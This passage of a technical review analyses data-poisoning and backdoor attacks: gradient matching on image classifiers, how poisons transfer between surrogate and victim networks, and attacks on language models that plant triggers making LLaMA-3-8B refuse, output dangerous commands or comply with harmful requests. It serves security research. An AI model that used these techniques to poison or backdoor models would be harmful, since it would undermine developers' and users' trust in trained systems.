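| Simple | Strong | 0%, 2.5% | 2.5%, 32.5% |
| Strong | Simple | 0%, 16.0% | 1.7%, 15.0% |

For ordinary images, the attack gave the target the chosen label only when both networks used simple augmentation, so a mismatch in augmentation can hurt transfer even when the architecture is the same. Training for 800 epochs instead of 100 with strong augmentation reduced even the top-ten rate to zero. By comparison, Geiping and colleagues misled a ResNet-18 on ImageNet 80% of the time with a budget of 0.05% and ε = 8. The larger budget per target could account for much of that difference, so these results do not show that transformers are harder to poison.

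Success rates from 2020 and 2021 may therefore overstate how often the poisons work on victims trained with newer recipes. But strong augmentation does not always stop the poisons. When Souri and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 victim with mixup, which blends pairs of images and their labels, Sleeper Agent's success rate fell from 85.27% to 69.75%.

Bouaziz and colleagues also tested transfer between transformers and ResNets. They used noise as the keys, and always trained the surrogate with simple augmentation and the victim with strong augmentation. The numbers are top-ten rates, for which chance is 1%.

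| Surrogate | DeiT-tiny victim | DeiT-small victim | DeiT-medium victim | ResNet-18 victim | ResNet-34 victim | ResNet-50 victim |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT-tiny | 12.5% | 37.5% | 52.5% | 10.0% | 10.0% | 12.5% |
| DeiT-small | 12.5% | 32.5% | 60.0% | – | – | – |
| DeiT-medium | 10.0% | 22.5% | 47.5% | – | – | – |
| ResNet-18 | 7.5% | 10.0% | 10.0% | 55.0% | 52.5% | 15.0% |
| ResNet-34 | – | – | – | 22.5% | 30.0% | 12.5% |
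| ResNet-50 | – | – | – | 55.0% | 62.5% | 37.5% |

Between the two families, about one key in ten worked. Bouaziz and colleagues call these results "less conclusive", and they may not reflect any transfer. Where the table has 10.0%, exactly one of the ten keys worked in each of the four victims. This could happen without any poisons if networks tend to assign all noise images to the same few classes and one key's random label is among them. For a single victim, the probability that at least one key works this way is about 10%. Bouaziz and colleagues combined the four victims into a probability of about 1.6%, but this treats them as independent tests although they share the same keys. They do not report the top-ten rate for networks trained on clean data, which would show whether the keys work without poisons.

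Poisons often transferred much better within an architecture family, even though the augmentation differed there too. On a DeiT-medium victim, poisons from DeiT-tiny worked for 52.5% of keys, while poisons from ResNet-18 worked for 10.0%. The architecture family therefore matters in addition to the augmentation.

Transfer also depends on direction within a family. Poisons made with ResNet-50 worked for 55.0% of keys on ResNet-18, but poisons made with ResNet-18 worked for only 15.0% of keys on ResNet-50. DeiT-tiny and DeiT-medium show a similar gap. Most of this difference seems to come from the victim, because DeiT-tiny was hard to influence with any surrogate and DeiT-medium was much easier. Larger transformers were more susceptible, but among the ResNets the largest was the least susceptible.

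The success rate also depends on the surrogate. ResNet-34 was a worse surrogate than ResNet-18 or ResNet-50 for all three ResNet victims, including another ResNet-34. The exact order is uncertain because the rates varied between victims, with standard deviations of up to 31 percentage points. But a surrogate with the victim's architecture is evidently not always the best choice.

### When there are only a few poisons

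The attacks on CIFAR-10 described so far used 500 poisons. *Generating Potent Poisons and Backdoors from Scratch with Guided Diffusion* (Souri, Bansal and colleagues, 2024) studied attacks with 25 to 100. It replaced the randomly chosen training images with synthetic ones from a diffusion model, an image generator that starts from noise and removes it step by step. At each step, the matching loss nudges the image towards one that would make a good poison. The attacker then perturbs the finished images by ordinary gradient matching and keeps those with the lowest loss.

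The epsilon bound restricts the attacker less here, because it limits only the change to an image that the attacker has already designed for poisoning. The generated images still look correctly labelled. Human annotators put 96.8% of them in the intended class, compared with 93% of natural CIFAR-10 images.

The following results are averages over ten trials of backdoor attacks with 50 poisons (0.1% of the data) and ε = 16. The mixed set of surrogates contains two ResNet-18, two MobileNet-V2 and two VGG11 networks.

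| Attack | Surrogates | ResNet-18 victim | ResNet-34 victim | MobileNet-V2 victim | VGG11 victim |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sleeper Agent | ResNet-18 | 29.11% | 15.74% | 9.20% | 11.20% |
| Guided diffusion | ResNet-18 | 47.71% | 39.64% | 13.24% | 12.62% |
| Sleeper Agent | Six mixed | 20.25% | – | 7.35% | 14.89% |
| Guided diffusion | Six mixed | 24.16% | – | 14.65% | 19.30% |

Better starting images from guided diffusion helped mainly on networks in the surrogate's own family. With a ResNet-18 surrogate, they raised the poisons' success rate by 19 points on ResNet-18 and 24 on ResNet-34, but by only 4 on MobileNet-V2 and about 1 on VGG11.

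With a budget of 50 images, mixing surrogates raised the success of guided diffusion on VGG11 by 7 points but halved it on ResNet-18. In the targeted attack with 500 poisons, mixing did not clearly reduce success on ResNet-18, probably because 500 images offer much more room than 50 to match the gradients of three architectures at once.

Targeted attacks also transfer better to related architectures. With 100 poisons crafted on a ResNet-18, ordinary gradient matching succeeded 35% of the time on ResNet-34 and never on MobileNet-V2. Guided diffusion raised these rates to 52.5% and 13.75%. With 500 poisons and the stricter bound of ε = 8, ordinary gradient matching succeeded on 36% of MobileNet-V2 victims, so how close ResNet-18 and MobileNet-V2 appear depends on the budget.

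This is one reason a success rate alone cannot show whether alignment carried over to the victim. In the earlier invented example, an alignment of 0.4 was too low to reduce the adversarial loss at a budget of 1% and a gradient norm of 2. At a budget of 2%, the poisons contribute +0.016 and the clean data −0.0098, so the adversarial loss falls even though the alignment is still 0.4. Conversely, an attack can fail despite a higher alignment if the poison gradients are small.

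## Whether alignment on the surrogate predicts success on the victim

After crafting the poisons, an attacker knows the matching loss on the surrogate. This loss predicts success on the victim only if poisons with better alignment on the surrogate also have better alignment on the victim, and better alignment on the victim makes success more likely. One could test the first condition directly by computing the poison-target alignment of the same poisons on the surrogate and on victims with another architecture, but no published study appears to have done this. The curves of Souri and colleagues provide evidence about the second condition, but they cover three settings and one architecture. Demontis and colleagues compared the input gradients of surrogates with those of other kinds of victims, not their poison-target alignment.

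Even if both links hold, surrogate alignment can be a weak predictor of success. Suppose that across many attacks, surrogate alignment correlates at 0.6 with victim alignment, and victim alignment correlates at 0.6 with success. If surrogate alignment is related to success only through victim alignment, its correlation with success is 0.36, which accounts for 13% of the variance. Without that assumption, the correlation could be anywhere from −0.28 to 1. Most of the available experiments don't measure the victim's gradients. They compare the attacker's choices with the success rate, so they test both links at once.

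### Poisons with a low matching loss that fail

Data augmentation gives the clearest example of a misleading matching loss. Geiping and colleagues made CIFAR-10 poisons without random shifts and flips, using a 1% budget and ε = 16. These poisons succeeded 100% of the time on victims trained without augmentation and 32.5% on victims trained with it. The attacker's matching loss does not depend on whether the victim uses augmentation, so it cannot be used to predict this difference.

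The poisons' alignment on the surrogate was computed on unshifted images, which a victim that uses data augmentation rarely trains on. In this set-up, the victim pads each image by four pixels on each side, crops it back to its original size at a random position, and flips it half the time. This gives 81 possible crops and, with flips, 162 versions of each image. Over 40 epochs, about 78% of the poisons never appear in their original form.

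Augmentation during crafting, which raises success on augmenting victims to 91.25%, probably also raises the matching loss, because matching the adversarial gradient with many versions of each image is harder than with one. Geiping and colleagues do not report the loss. Eight surrogates without augmentation reached 78.75%. (The table lists the victims in that row as training without augmentation, but the caption presents augmentation as a replacement for the eight surrogates, so this is probably a misprint.)

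Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2024) found in *Generalizable Targeted Data Poisoning against Varying Physical Objects* that augmentation during crafting made poisons more successful when the victim also used augmentation, but less successful when it did not. They gave the attacker ten photographs of a car from different angles and measured success on the other photographs of the same car. When the victim used augmentation, cosine matching succeeded 82.40% of the time if the attacker also used it and 38.76% if not. When the victim did not, the rates were 12.14% with augmentation by the attacker and 39.26% without it.

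Other processing of the training images can also break the attack. When the victim compressed all training images as JPEGs, the success rate of Chen and colleagues' own attack fell from 90.13% to 0.07%, and validation accuracy fell from 91.99% to 83.60%. Reducing the number of colour levels cut the success rate to 2.48% and lowered accuracy less, to 89.28%. Gaussian blur had almost no effect on either measure.

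A low matching loss can also be misleading when there are several targets. If the attacker matches the sum of T perpendicular adversarial gradients of equal length, poisons with a perfect alignment of 1 to the sum have an alignment of only $1/\sqrt{T}$ to each target's gradient, or 0.5 for four targets. In Geiping and colleagues' experiments, the success rate per target fell from 90% with one target to 65% with four and 31% with six, even though they kept the budget at 1% per target. They chose the targets at random from one class and note that the images had little else in common.

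### More steps and more restarts

Most of the evidence that better matching helps comes from experiments that vary how thoroughly the attacker optimises. When Geiping and colleagues cut the number of crafting steps from the usual 250 to 50, the attack's success rate on ResNet-18 victims fell from 91.25% to 40%. The standard errors are about 6 and 11 percentage points, so the drop is unlikely to be due to chance. The extra steps serve only to lower the matching loss, which suggests that at least part of the improvement in matching carries over to networks with new random weights.

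But the additional steps could help in other ways. They expose the poisons to more random shifts and flips, and they may change the direction of the poisons' gradients and also make them longer. Geiping and colleagues do not report the matching loss or the gradient lengths after 50 and 250 steps, so it is unclear how much alignment improved alongside the 51-point gain.

Restarts are a better test of the matching loss, because the attacker uses the loss to choose among sets of poisons that share the same images, target, surrogate and number of steps. Geiping and colleagues found that success rose with the number of restarts, even with a single surrogate. If the matching loss did not help predict success on the victim, choosing the set with the lowest loss from eight restarts would work no better than choosing one at random.

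Both experiments used the same architecture for surrogate and victim and compared poisons for the same target, so they support using the matching loss to choose between candidate poisons for one attack. They do not show that a loss of 0.3 predicts the same chance of success for an otter target as for a warthog target, or against a ResNet victim as against a VGG.

### Matching length as well as direction

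Cosine matching ignores the length of the poisons' gradients. Geiping and colleagues also tried minimising the squared Euclidean distance between the adversarial gradient and the poisons' average gradient, which depends on both length and direction. On ResNet-18, this lowered the success rate from 91.25% to 61.25%.

However, Euclidean matching worked better than cosine matching when Geiping and colleagues reduced the first stage of a ResNet-18 from the standard 64 channels to fewer than 16. Cosine matching became more successful as width increased, but Euclidean matching did not. They suggest that cosine matching can exploit the greater capacity of wide networks. Alternatively, direction may be easier to match in a thin network because it has far fewer weights, with a quarter of the channels leaving roughly a sixteenth of the weights. The length of the gradients would then limit the attack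 more than their direction.

The two losses can prefer different poisons even on the surrogate. Let $a$ be the adversarial gradient, $g_p$ the poisons' average gradient, c their cosine, and ρ the ratio of their lengths, $\|g_p\|/\|a\|$. Then

$$\frac{\|a-g_p\|^2}{\|a\|^2}=1-2c\rho+\rho^2$$

If the poisons' gradient is short, ρ² is negligible, and minimising the distance amounts to maximising cρ. This product determines how much the poisons lower the adversarial loss in a small training step. In this invented example, cosine matching prefers the first set of poisons and Euclidean matching the second:

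| Poisons | Cosine c | Length ratio ρ | Squared distance relative to $\|a\|^2$ | cρ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First set | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.89 | 0.06 |
| Second set | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.88 | 0.08 |

At the surrogate's weights, the second set lowers the adversarial loss by one-third more per small step than the first. It keeps this advantage on the victim only if its gradients are still longer there than the first set's.

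### Why equal cosines can have unequal effects

Chen and colleagues argue more formally that length should be taken into account. They consider two sets of poisons whose gradients, at the same weights, have the same positive cosine $c$ with the adversarial gradient $a$. The first set's gradient is shorter than $c\|a\|$, and the second set's gradient is closer to $a$ in Euclidean distance. By the formula above, the second gradient must be longer, so a training step on the second set should lower the adversarial loss more.

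They extend this to photographs the attacker has never seen. If an unseen photograph's adversarial gradient is close enough to $a$, the second set also lowers that photograph's loss more than the first does. When both sets' gradients point in the same direction, "close enough" means within a distance of $c\|a\|$. Chen and colleagues take $c$ to be close to 1, which makes the guarantee broad. If $c$ were 0.4, the guarantee would cover only photographs whose gradients differ from $a$ by less than 40% of its length.

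The argument is right for small steps, but the proposition doesn't limit the step size, and the proof leaves out the higher-order terms of the loss. For a counterexample with one weight, suppose the adversarial loss is w²/2 and w starts at 1, where the gradient of this loss is 1. Suppose also that the two sets of poisons have gradients of 0.5 and 0.9. With a step size of 1.5, the smaller gradient moves w to 0.25, where the adversarial loss is about 0.03. The larger one overshoots to −0.35, where the loss is about 0.06. Such overshoot is probably uncommon in practice, because poisons make up only a small share of each batch on average.

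The proof also leaves out the clean data, but including it does not weaken the argument. At the same weights, clean images contribute the same amount in both cases, so the longer poison gradient still lowers the loss more. The gradient's length may also determine whether the loss falls at all, as in the earlier example with 1% poisons.

A more serious limitation is that the proposition covers only one step from one set of weights. After that step, the two victims have different weights, and their cosines may no longer be equal. The attacker also matches lengths on the surrogate, and the argument does not show that poisons with longer gradients there also have longer gradients on the victim. The proposition therefore shows that the cosine leaves out something that matters, but not that Euclidean matching works better.

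In a cleaner test, an experimenter would multiply the poisons' loss by a constant greater than one during the victim's training, which the attacker could not do. At any given weights, this lengthens the poisons' gradients without changing their directions.

### The choice of loss and the victim's architecture

Chen and colleagues propose a combined loss, the squared Euclidean distance multiplied by one minus the cosine. They tested it on the benchmark of Schwarzschild and colleagues, with 500 poisons, ε = 8 and ResNet-18 surrogates:

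| Loss the attacker minimises | ResNet-18 victim | MobileNet-V2 victim | VGG11 victim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine | 45% | 36% | 8% |
| Euclidean | 19% | 7% | 30% |
| Combined | 52% | 42% | 20% |
| Combined, with retraining | 38% | 27% | 6% |
| Combined, four surrogates | 61% | 57% | 19% |

Changing from cosine to Euclidean matching cut the success rate by more than half on ResNet-18 and by four fifths on MobileNet-V2, but almost quadrupled it on VGG11. With about 100 trials per cell, chance is unlikely to explain these differences. The cosine figures are identical to those of Geiping and colleagues, so Chen and colleagues probably copied them, and small differences between the two set-ups could affect the comparison.

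The Euclidean poisons presumably had a lower cosine on the surrogate than those made by maximising the cosine, although Chen and colleagues do not report either value for the benchmark. If so, ranking the two sets by surrogate alignment gives the right order for ResNet-18 and MobileNet-V2 but the wrong order for VGG11. No single number computed on the surrogate can rank the two sets correctly for all three victims.

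The combined loss beat cosine matching on every victim. Its gains of 7 points on ResNet-18 and 6 on MobileNet-V2 could be due to chance, but the 12-point gain on VGG11 probably is not. Retraining the surrogate on the poisoned data lowered success on all three victims, although it had helped Sleeper Agent considerably. Chen and colleagues do not explain the drop, but it suggests that making the surrogate's training data more like the victim's does not always produce better poisons.

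In their experiments with cars, Chen and colleagues also used a VGG11 surrogate, with ε = 16 and four rounds of retraining. One victim was LeViT-384, which combines convolutions with transformer attention layers.

| Victim | Cosine | Euclidean | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG11 | 75.15% | 77.30% | 84.44% |
| ResNet-18 | 61.13% | 69.67% | 80.17% |
| MobileNet-V2 | 41.46% | 74.20% | 74.42% |
| LeViT-384 | 51.34% | 59.45% | 61.09% |

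Cosine and Euclidean matching did about equally well on victims with the surrogate's architecture, VGG11, but Euclidean matching was ahead by 33 points on MobileNet-V2. Testing poisons on newly trained networks of the surrogate's architecture can therefore miss a large difference in transfer, even though it takes much more compute than reading off the matching loss.

Neither Euclidean nor cosine matching is better in general. When the surrogate and victim had the same architecture, switching from cosine to Euclidean matching raised success on the car photographs from 30% to 75% for a small convolutional network, but lowered it from 48% to 17% for a ResNet-18 trained on 100 ImageNet classes. The ImageNet runs used a tighter bound (ε = 8) than the others (ε = 16), but this probably doesn't explain the difference, because Geiping and colleagues found cosine matching much better at ε = 16.

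Gradient length may matter more when the victim does not use augmentation. When neither side augmented its images, Euclidean matching raised success on the cars from 39% to 81%. A network that sees exactly the same images in every epoch fits them sooner, so the poisons' gradients probably shrink sooner too, and poisons with longer gradients could keep their influence longer. This is a guess, because Chen and colleagues did not measure the gradients on these victims.

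### Good results on one architecture and poor transfer

The surrogate's architecture matters as much as the loss. Chen and colleagues made poisons with the combined loss on each of four architectures and tested them on all four. The last column averages their results for the three architectures that the attacker did not use:

| Surrogate | Success on its own architecture | Average success on the other three |
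|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 90.13% | 22.69% |
| VGG11 | 84.44% | 71.89% |
| LeViT-384 | 81.97% | 34.75% |
| MobileNet-V2 | 81.87% | 35.66% |

Poisons made on ResNet-18 had the highest success rate on their own architecture and the lowest on the others. Transfer also depended heavily on direction, as in the Sleeper Agent experiments. Poisons made on VGG11 succeeded 80% of the time on ResNet-18, compared with 17% in the reverse direction.

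A measure proposed by Demontis and colleagues could help explain why attacks built on some surrogates transfer badly. They retrain the surrogate on different samples of data and calculate the variance of its loss at the attack point. If the variance is high, the points with a favourable loss for the attacker probably differ from one trained network to the next, and the attack is less likely to transfer.

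For gradient matching, an attacker could compute the matching loss of the finished poisons on several networks that were not used to craft them. A much higher loss on these networks than on the original surrogate would mean that the poisons had overfitted to the surrogate. Including other architectures among these networks would test the first link directly.

### Which targets are easy to poison

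Some targets are much easier to poison than others, and Xu and colleagues tried to predict which ones without running an attack. Their main measure is ergodic prediction accuracy (EPA), which is how often networks trained on clean data classify an image correctly over the whole of training. For CIFAR-10 they averaged it over 100 training runs of 40 epochs each, so an image with an EPA of 1 was classified correctly in every epoch of every run.

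High-EPA targets are harder to poison, but among random airplanes, EPA had a correlation of only −0.14 with the success of gradient matching, so a linear fit explains about 2% of the variance. For Bullseye Polytope, the correlation was −0.51, which explains about 26%.

The relationship between EPA and success may not be linear, because small differences in EPA near the top of the scale can go with large differences in success. Xu and colleagues compared two groups of airplane images that the attacker wanted the network to label "bird". The attack succeeded 47% of the time on the group with an average EPA of 0.996 and 91% of the time on the group with an average of 0.925. Clean networks were slightly more confident about the second group at the end of training, so ranking the groups by final confidence would have put them in the wrong order.

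Some attacks on low-EPA targets may succeed without poisons. One photograph of a car had an EPA of 0.03, meaning clean networks almost always mislabelled it, and its attack success rate was 98.61%. Xu and colleagues found that a clean network already gave the target the adversarial label in 1,135 of the 9,000 pairs of target and adversarial label in their main experiment. They excluded these pairs when comparing adversarial labels, but do not mention doing so when comparing high-EPA and low-EPA targets.

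Raising the poison budget from 1% to 5% increased success on ten high-EPA images, the hardest targets, only from 64% to 72.5%. Success on ten low-EPA images was already 70% at a budget of 0.1%. If alignment and gradient length stayed the same, five times as many poisons would have about five times the effect on each training step. The small gain for the hard targets suggests that alignment or gradient length on the victim fell as the budget grew, or that alignment was too poor for more poisons to help.

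EPA also separated easy from hard targets on a second architecture, VGG-13. The following are success rates for gradient matching on CIFAR-10 with two different adversarial labels:

| Targets | First label | Second label |
|---|---|---|
| High EPA | 9% | 22% |
| Middle EPA | 97% | 78% |
| Low EPA | 100% | 100% |

Low EPA did not predict higher success on TinyImageNet, where Xu and colleagues used a VGG-16 and a poison budget of 0.05%. The low-EPA targets had the lowest success rates, 25% and 53%, compared with 66% and 78% for the high-EPA targets. They attribute this to underfitting, because the dataset has only 500 images per class and predictions fluctuate a lot during training.

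All these attacks assumed the attacker knew the victim's architecture. The VGG-13 results therefore show that EPA can be useful for more than one architecture, but not that a target that is hard to poison through a ResNet-18 surrogate is also hard to poison on a VGG victim. Xu and colleagues chose this setting to measure the strongest threat, and they note that attacks through surrogates do much worse.

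### How much variation is left to explain

The spread in success rates is far too large to be explained by chance differences between training runs. In Xu and colleagues' 900 attacks on airplanes, the average success rate was about 79%. If every attack had that chance of success on each of its eight victims, about 15% would succeed on all eight and 1% on three or fewer. The actual shares were 59% and 17%. Most attacks therefore either work on nearly every victim or have a weakness that persists across victims.

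EPA accounts for little of this spread among randomly chosen airplanes, so alignment could explain much of the rest. Other possible causes are the adversarial label, the choice of images to alter, the length of the poisons' gradients, and how far the adversarial loss has to fall before the label changes. Target difficulty and alignment also overlap, since a target whose adversarial gradient is hard to match within the epsilon bound may be hard to poison for that reason.

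Xu and colleagues made one set of poisons for each target and label, so their success rates cannot separate the quality of the poisons from the difficulty of the task. The restarts produce eight sets of poisons for the same target, label and images. Training victims of several architectures on each set would show whether the matching loss predicts success when the difficulty stays the same. If it does not, measuring alignment on those victims would show whether the loss fails to predict alignment on the victim or that alignment fails to predict success.

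## Evidence from language models and training-data attribution

Training-data attribution estimates how much a single training example changes a single prediction, and it also raises the question of whether a gradient score computed on one network holds on another. Retraining the network without the example and comparing the predictions measures the effect directly, but doing this for every example takes far too much computation. Gradient-based methods instead estimate the effect from one or a few trained networks.

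The simplest attribution estimate applies the one-step result for poisons to any training example. If $g_i$ is the gradient of the loss on example i and $a$ is the gradient of the loss on the test input, a small gradient-descent step of size α on example i changes the test loss by about $-\alpha\langle a,g_i\rangle$. For a poison and its target, dividing the inner product by the lengths of the two gradients gives the poison-target alignment of that one poison. Attribution scores a fixed example, whereas gradient matching changes the example to raise its score.

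### Curvature and averaging over networks

The inner product describes a single step, but the network keeps training on everything else. Influence functions estimate where the weights would settle if example i counted slightly more in the training loss. In the notation used here, the formula that Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, give for the resulting change in the test loss is

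$$\mathcal{I}(i)=-\,a^\top H^{-1} g_i$$

where H is the table of second derivatives of the training loss at the trained weights. A negative value means that giving the example more weight lowers the test loss. The inverse of H shrinks the directions in which the training loss curves steeply, because there the other examples soon pull the weights back.

This correction can change the sign of the estimate. Suppose a network has two weights, and the training loss has curvature 100 along the first and 1 along the second. The test gradient $a$ is (1, 1) and the example's gradient $g_i$ is (1, −0.5). Their cosine is 0.32, so a small step on the example lowers the test loss. But $a^\top H^{-1}g_i$ is 0.01 − 0.5 = −0.49, so once training has converged, the example has raised the test loss. Poison-target alignment leaves out this effect of the rest of the training data, which is almost entirely clean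 for a poisoned victim.

Influence functions are hard to apply to deep networks for the same reasons as the exact approach to poisoning. H is large, and both methods assume that training has reached a minimum. TRAK, a common approximation, compresses all gradients by random projection and estimates the curvature from the gradients of training examples.

Attribution methods can also average their scores over several trained networks, which removes some of the noise from random initial weights and batch order. Suppose each score is the sum of a part that all networks share, with standard deviation 1, and a part specific to each network, with standard deviation 2. Scores from two single networks then have a correlation of only 0.2, while averages over two separate groups of ten networks have a correlation of 0.71. Averaged scores can therefore agree well even when individual networks agree poorly.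 An attacker can average over ten surrogates, but the victim is one network, so in this example the correlation between the attacker's scores and the victim's rises only to 0.38.

### Agreement between sizes and architectures

Attribution takes a lot of compute for large models, so researchers often calculate the scores on a smaller proxy, which plays the same role as the attacker's surrogate. In *Small-to-Large Generalization*, Khaddaj, Engstrom and Mądry (2025) tested how well this works. They trained language models with 40 to 760 million parameters on each of ten training sets, such as text from Wikipedia, and measured each model's loss on six test sets. For each test set, they correlated a small model's losses with those of the largest model across the ten training sets.

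Models with 57 million parameters, trained with 175 times less compute than the largest model, generally had losses that were highly correlated with the largest model's. At 40 million parameters and 370 times less compute, the correlation was still high on four test sets but weaker on SQuAD and TriviaQA, which test question answering. Small models could be useful proxies even on tasks they performed poorly. On two tasks, they did no better than random guessing, but their losses still correlated with the large model's.

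These experiments changed the whole training set, a much larger change than altering 0.1% of the images in one. They also mostly averaged results over a test set, while an attacker cares about one target. The correlation between the 57-million-parameter models and the largest was high for the great majority of individual questions in HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible sentence endings, but less so for those in SQuAD.

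Khaddaj and colleagues studied a case closer to the attacker's problem, using ResNets of different widths. They used TRAK to score the effect of every training image on a test image. To check the scores, they trained networks on random subsets of the data and predicted each network's loss on the test image by adding up the scores of the images in its subset. The rank correlation between predicted and actual losses is the linear datamodeling score (LDS). On ImageNet, scores from the largest ResNet had an LDS of 0.21, and scores from ResNets up to 1,000 times smaller reached 0.19. On CIFAR-10, the LDS fell sharply only for ResNets more than 1,000 times smaller than the largest.

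The small drop in LDS from using a proxy is encouraging, but even the largest network's own scores predicted its losses poorly. Khaddaj and colleagues attribute this to the limits of current methods and the randomness of training. Two networks with similar LDS also may not rank the training images alike, because two sets of predictions that correlate at 0.21 and 0.19 with the same outcome could have any correlation with each other from −0.92 to almost 1. In the examples Khaddaj and colleagues show, however, networks of different sizes share many of their most helpful and most harmful images.

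All of those proxies belonged to the large model's own family. Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Training Data Attribution under Limited Access Constraints*, also tested proxies with other architectures. In their setting, someone who has the training data but not the trained model trains a proxy on the same data. Proxies from the model's family approximated its attribution scores well, even when their size differed. Randomly chosen proxies with a different architecture did not, even when trained to imitate the model's outputs.

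A proxy can learn to give the same answers as another model without responding to a training step in the same way. The earlier example of two small networks suggests why, since they had identical outputs but different cosines between parameter gradients.

Zhang and colleagues also found that scores from untrained networks were informative. This is expected if the tangent kernel already reflects the architecture before training. It also suggests that the scores partly measure simple resemblance between examples, which probably carries over between networks more easily than anything they learn.

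### Natural examples and optimised examples

Attribution studies mostly use examples that nobody designed to score highly. The scores from two networks can agree almost perfectly on such examples and still differ on the effect of an attacker's changes.

Suppose each network's score for an image depends on one strong feature and 100 weak ones. Across natural images, the features vary independently, with a standard deviation of 10 for the strong feature and 0.1 for each weak one. Both networks add the strong feature. Each network adds some of the weak features and subtracts the others, and the two networks use the same sign for exactly half of them. Their scores on natural images have a correlation of 0.99. An attacker who can change every feature by up to 1 can raise the first network's score by 101. The same changes raise the second network's score by only 1, because the effects of the weak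 features cancel.

Natural images hardly vary in the weak features, so the networks' disagreement about those features does not show until someone optimises against one of the networks. A gradient-matching attacker does this by changing thousands of pixels, each within a small limit. An attacker who only selects unaltered examples from a pool is less affected by the disagreement, because those examples still vary as natural data does. Language models provide evidence on both kinds of attack.

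### Gradient matching in language-model pre-training

*Winter Soldier* (Bouaziz, Usunier and colleagues, 2025) adapts Data Taggants, the method for marking image datasets, to the pre-training text of language models. The dataset's owner draws a secret prompt of 256 random tokens (words or pieces of words) and a secret response of one or more random tokens. The owner then adds poisoned text meant to teach a model to continue the prompt with the response, although the complete secret never appears in the data.

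The adversarial gradient here is the gradient of the loss on the secret response, given the secret prompt. The owner looks for a text whose training gradient has the highest possible cosine similarity with it. Words can't be changed slightly, as pixels can, so Bouaziz and colleagues give each position in the text a probability for every token in the vocabulary. At each position, they feed the surrogate model the average of the tokens' embeddings, weighted by these probabilities. They adjust the probabilities by gradient descent, then sample actual tokens from them. The objective matches each poison's gradient separately, whereas the attack on images matches the sum of the poisons' gradients.

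No epsilon bound constrains the poison texts, and they are gibberish. A standard quality classifier rated all of them low quality, so a developer could easily filter them out. In unfiltered data, the poisons made up less than 0.005% of the tokens but still worked on models trained from scratch with new initial weights.

To test transfer, Bouaziz and colleagues made poisons on models with 135 million, 360 million and 1.4 billion parameters and tried them on victims of all three sizes. Each test used four secrets with one-token responses. The results for the smallest victim were:

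| Surrogate | p-value | Secrets in the victim's top ten predictions |
|---|---|---|
| 135M | 8.13 × 10⁻⁴ | 1 of 4 |
| 360M | 2.48 × 10⁻⁷ | 2 of 4 |
| 1.4B | 3.37 × 10⁻¹¹ | 3 of 4 |

The p-value is the probability that a model never trained on the poisoned data would do at least as well. The owner drew each response at random from 49,136 tokens, so such a model has a 10 in 49,136 chance of ranking that response among its ten most likely tokens. The counts in the last column follow from this probability, because with four secrets the chances of at least one, two and three hits are exactly the three p-values.

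All three p-values are strong evidence that the victim learned from the poisons, including those made on larger models. They are much weaker evidence about which surrogate is best. The first and last p-values differ by seven orders of magnitude because of two additional secrets. If the 135M and 1.4B surrogates were equally good, a gap at least this large in either direction would arise about half the time. The 135M surrogate was also trained on 100 billion tokens, while the others were trained on 20 billion. The surrogate with the victim's architecture did worst here, as also happened with ResNet-34 in the image experiments, but the difference may be due to chance or to the training.

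These models share a tokenizer and the same basic design, so the experiment does not test transfer to a different architecture. Bouaziz and colleagues warn that the poisons may not work with another tokenizer.

The shared tokenizer also offers a simpler explanation for some of the transfer. The example poison that Bouaziz and colleagues print contains "Hop Walter", the last words of its secret sequence. Fragments of a secret could teach part of it to any model that reads the same tokens, just as a copy of the target under the adversarial label works on every network. Bouaziz and colleagues compared gradient matching with poisons that pair single tokens from the prompt with single tokens from the response. On a 360M victim, the pairs reached a p-value of 10⁻⁴ at best, compared with 10⁻¹⁴ for gradient matching, so the pairs alone do not explain the result. But the pairs kept the tokens as far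 apart as they were in the secret, so this test does not cover fragments of neighbouring words.

### Choosing poisons by their gradients

In *Pick Your Poison*, Muhamed, Diab and colleagues (2026) studied an attacker who selects poisons from a pool of 800 or 900 requests. The victim fine-tunes LLaMA-3-8B, an open language model, on 100 or 200 clean examples and two to five poisons. Each poison pairs a request containing a trigger phrase with a fixed response. In three settings, the attacker wants the trigger to make the model refuse harmless requests, output a dangerous computer command, or agree to harmful requests. Only the choice of requests from the pool varies.

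In the gradient methods, the attacker scores each candidate by comparing its gradient with the average gradient of the attack's loss on triggered prompts. The attacker then fine-tunes on each of the ten sets with the highest total scores and keeps the set that gives the lowest loss on triggered prompts. Muhamed and colleagues compared these methods with their own, SAILS, which uses the results of up to 1,500 fine-tuning runs to train a small text model to predict the success of a whole set.

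| How the attacker chose the poisons | Refusal | Command | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random (average) | 4% | 39% | 28% |
| Gradient cosine | 25% | 32% | 12% |
| Gradient inner product | 19% | 58% | 0% |
| TRAK | 37% | 57% | 0% |
| SAILS | 72% | 92% | 67% |

Averaged over the three settings, choosing by gradient cosine did no better than chance (23%, compared with 24%). This is a bad result for alignment as a predictor because the conditions favored the attacker, who computed the gradients on the victim's own model. Fine-tuning starts from known weights, so there was no transfer between networks. In a larger version of the experiment, gradient cosine averaged 27%, while the best of ten random sets averaged 34%.

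The comparison may put gradient scores at a disadvantage. All candidates already carry the trigger and the attacker's response, so their gradients may have cosines too similar to distinguish them well. In gradient matching on images, the attacker starts from ordinary training images and can probably raise the alignment much further.

Scoring poisons one at a time also ignores how they combine. In the refusal setting, the four candidates that worked best individually had a 49% success rate together, while Muhamed and colleagues reached 76% with a set they built up by testing every possible addition. Four copies of the single best candidate never succeeded, possibly because the unwanted parts of the gradients partly cancel only when the poisons differ.

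Muhamed and colleagues also adapted the objective of Geiping and colleagues to score the summed gradient of a set. In the command setting, this summed cosine reached 47%, compared with 32% for individual cosines. But they searched only among the 50 candidates with the highest TRAK scores, and taking the top TRAK candidates reached 57%. In the other two settings, the summed cosine was not among the ten best gradient-based methods. Matching the summed gradient at one set of weights evidently does not capture what makes these sets effective.

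TRAK has difficulty even with single poisons. When Muhamed and colleagues fine-tuned on each candidate alone and ranked the candidates by the resulting loss, the rank correlation with TRAK's scores was 0.52 for refusal, 0.23 for command and −0.17 for compliance. The researchers suggest that a score from one checkpoint does not capture how the model changes over many epochs.

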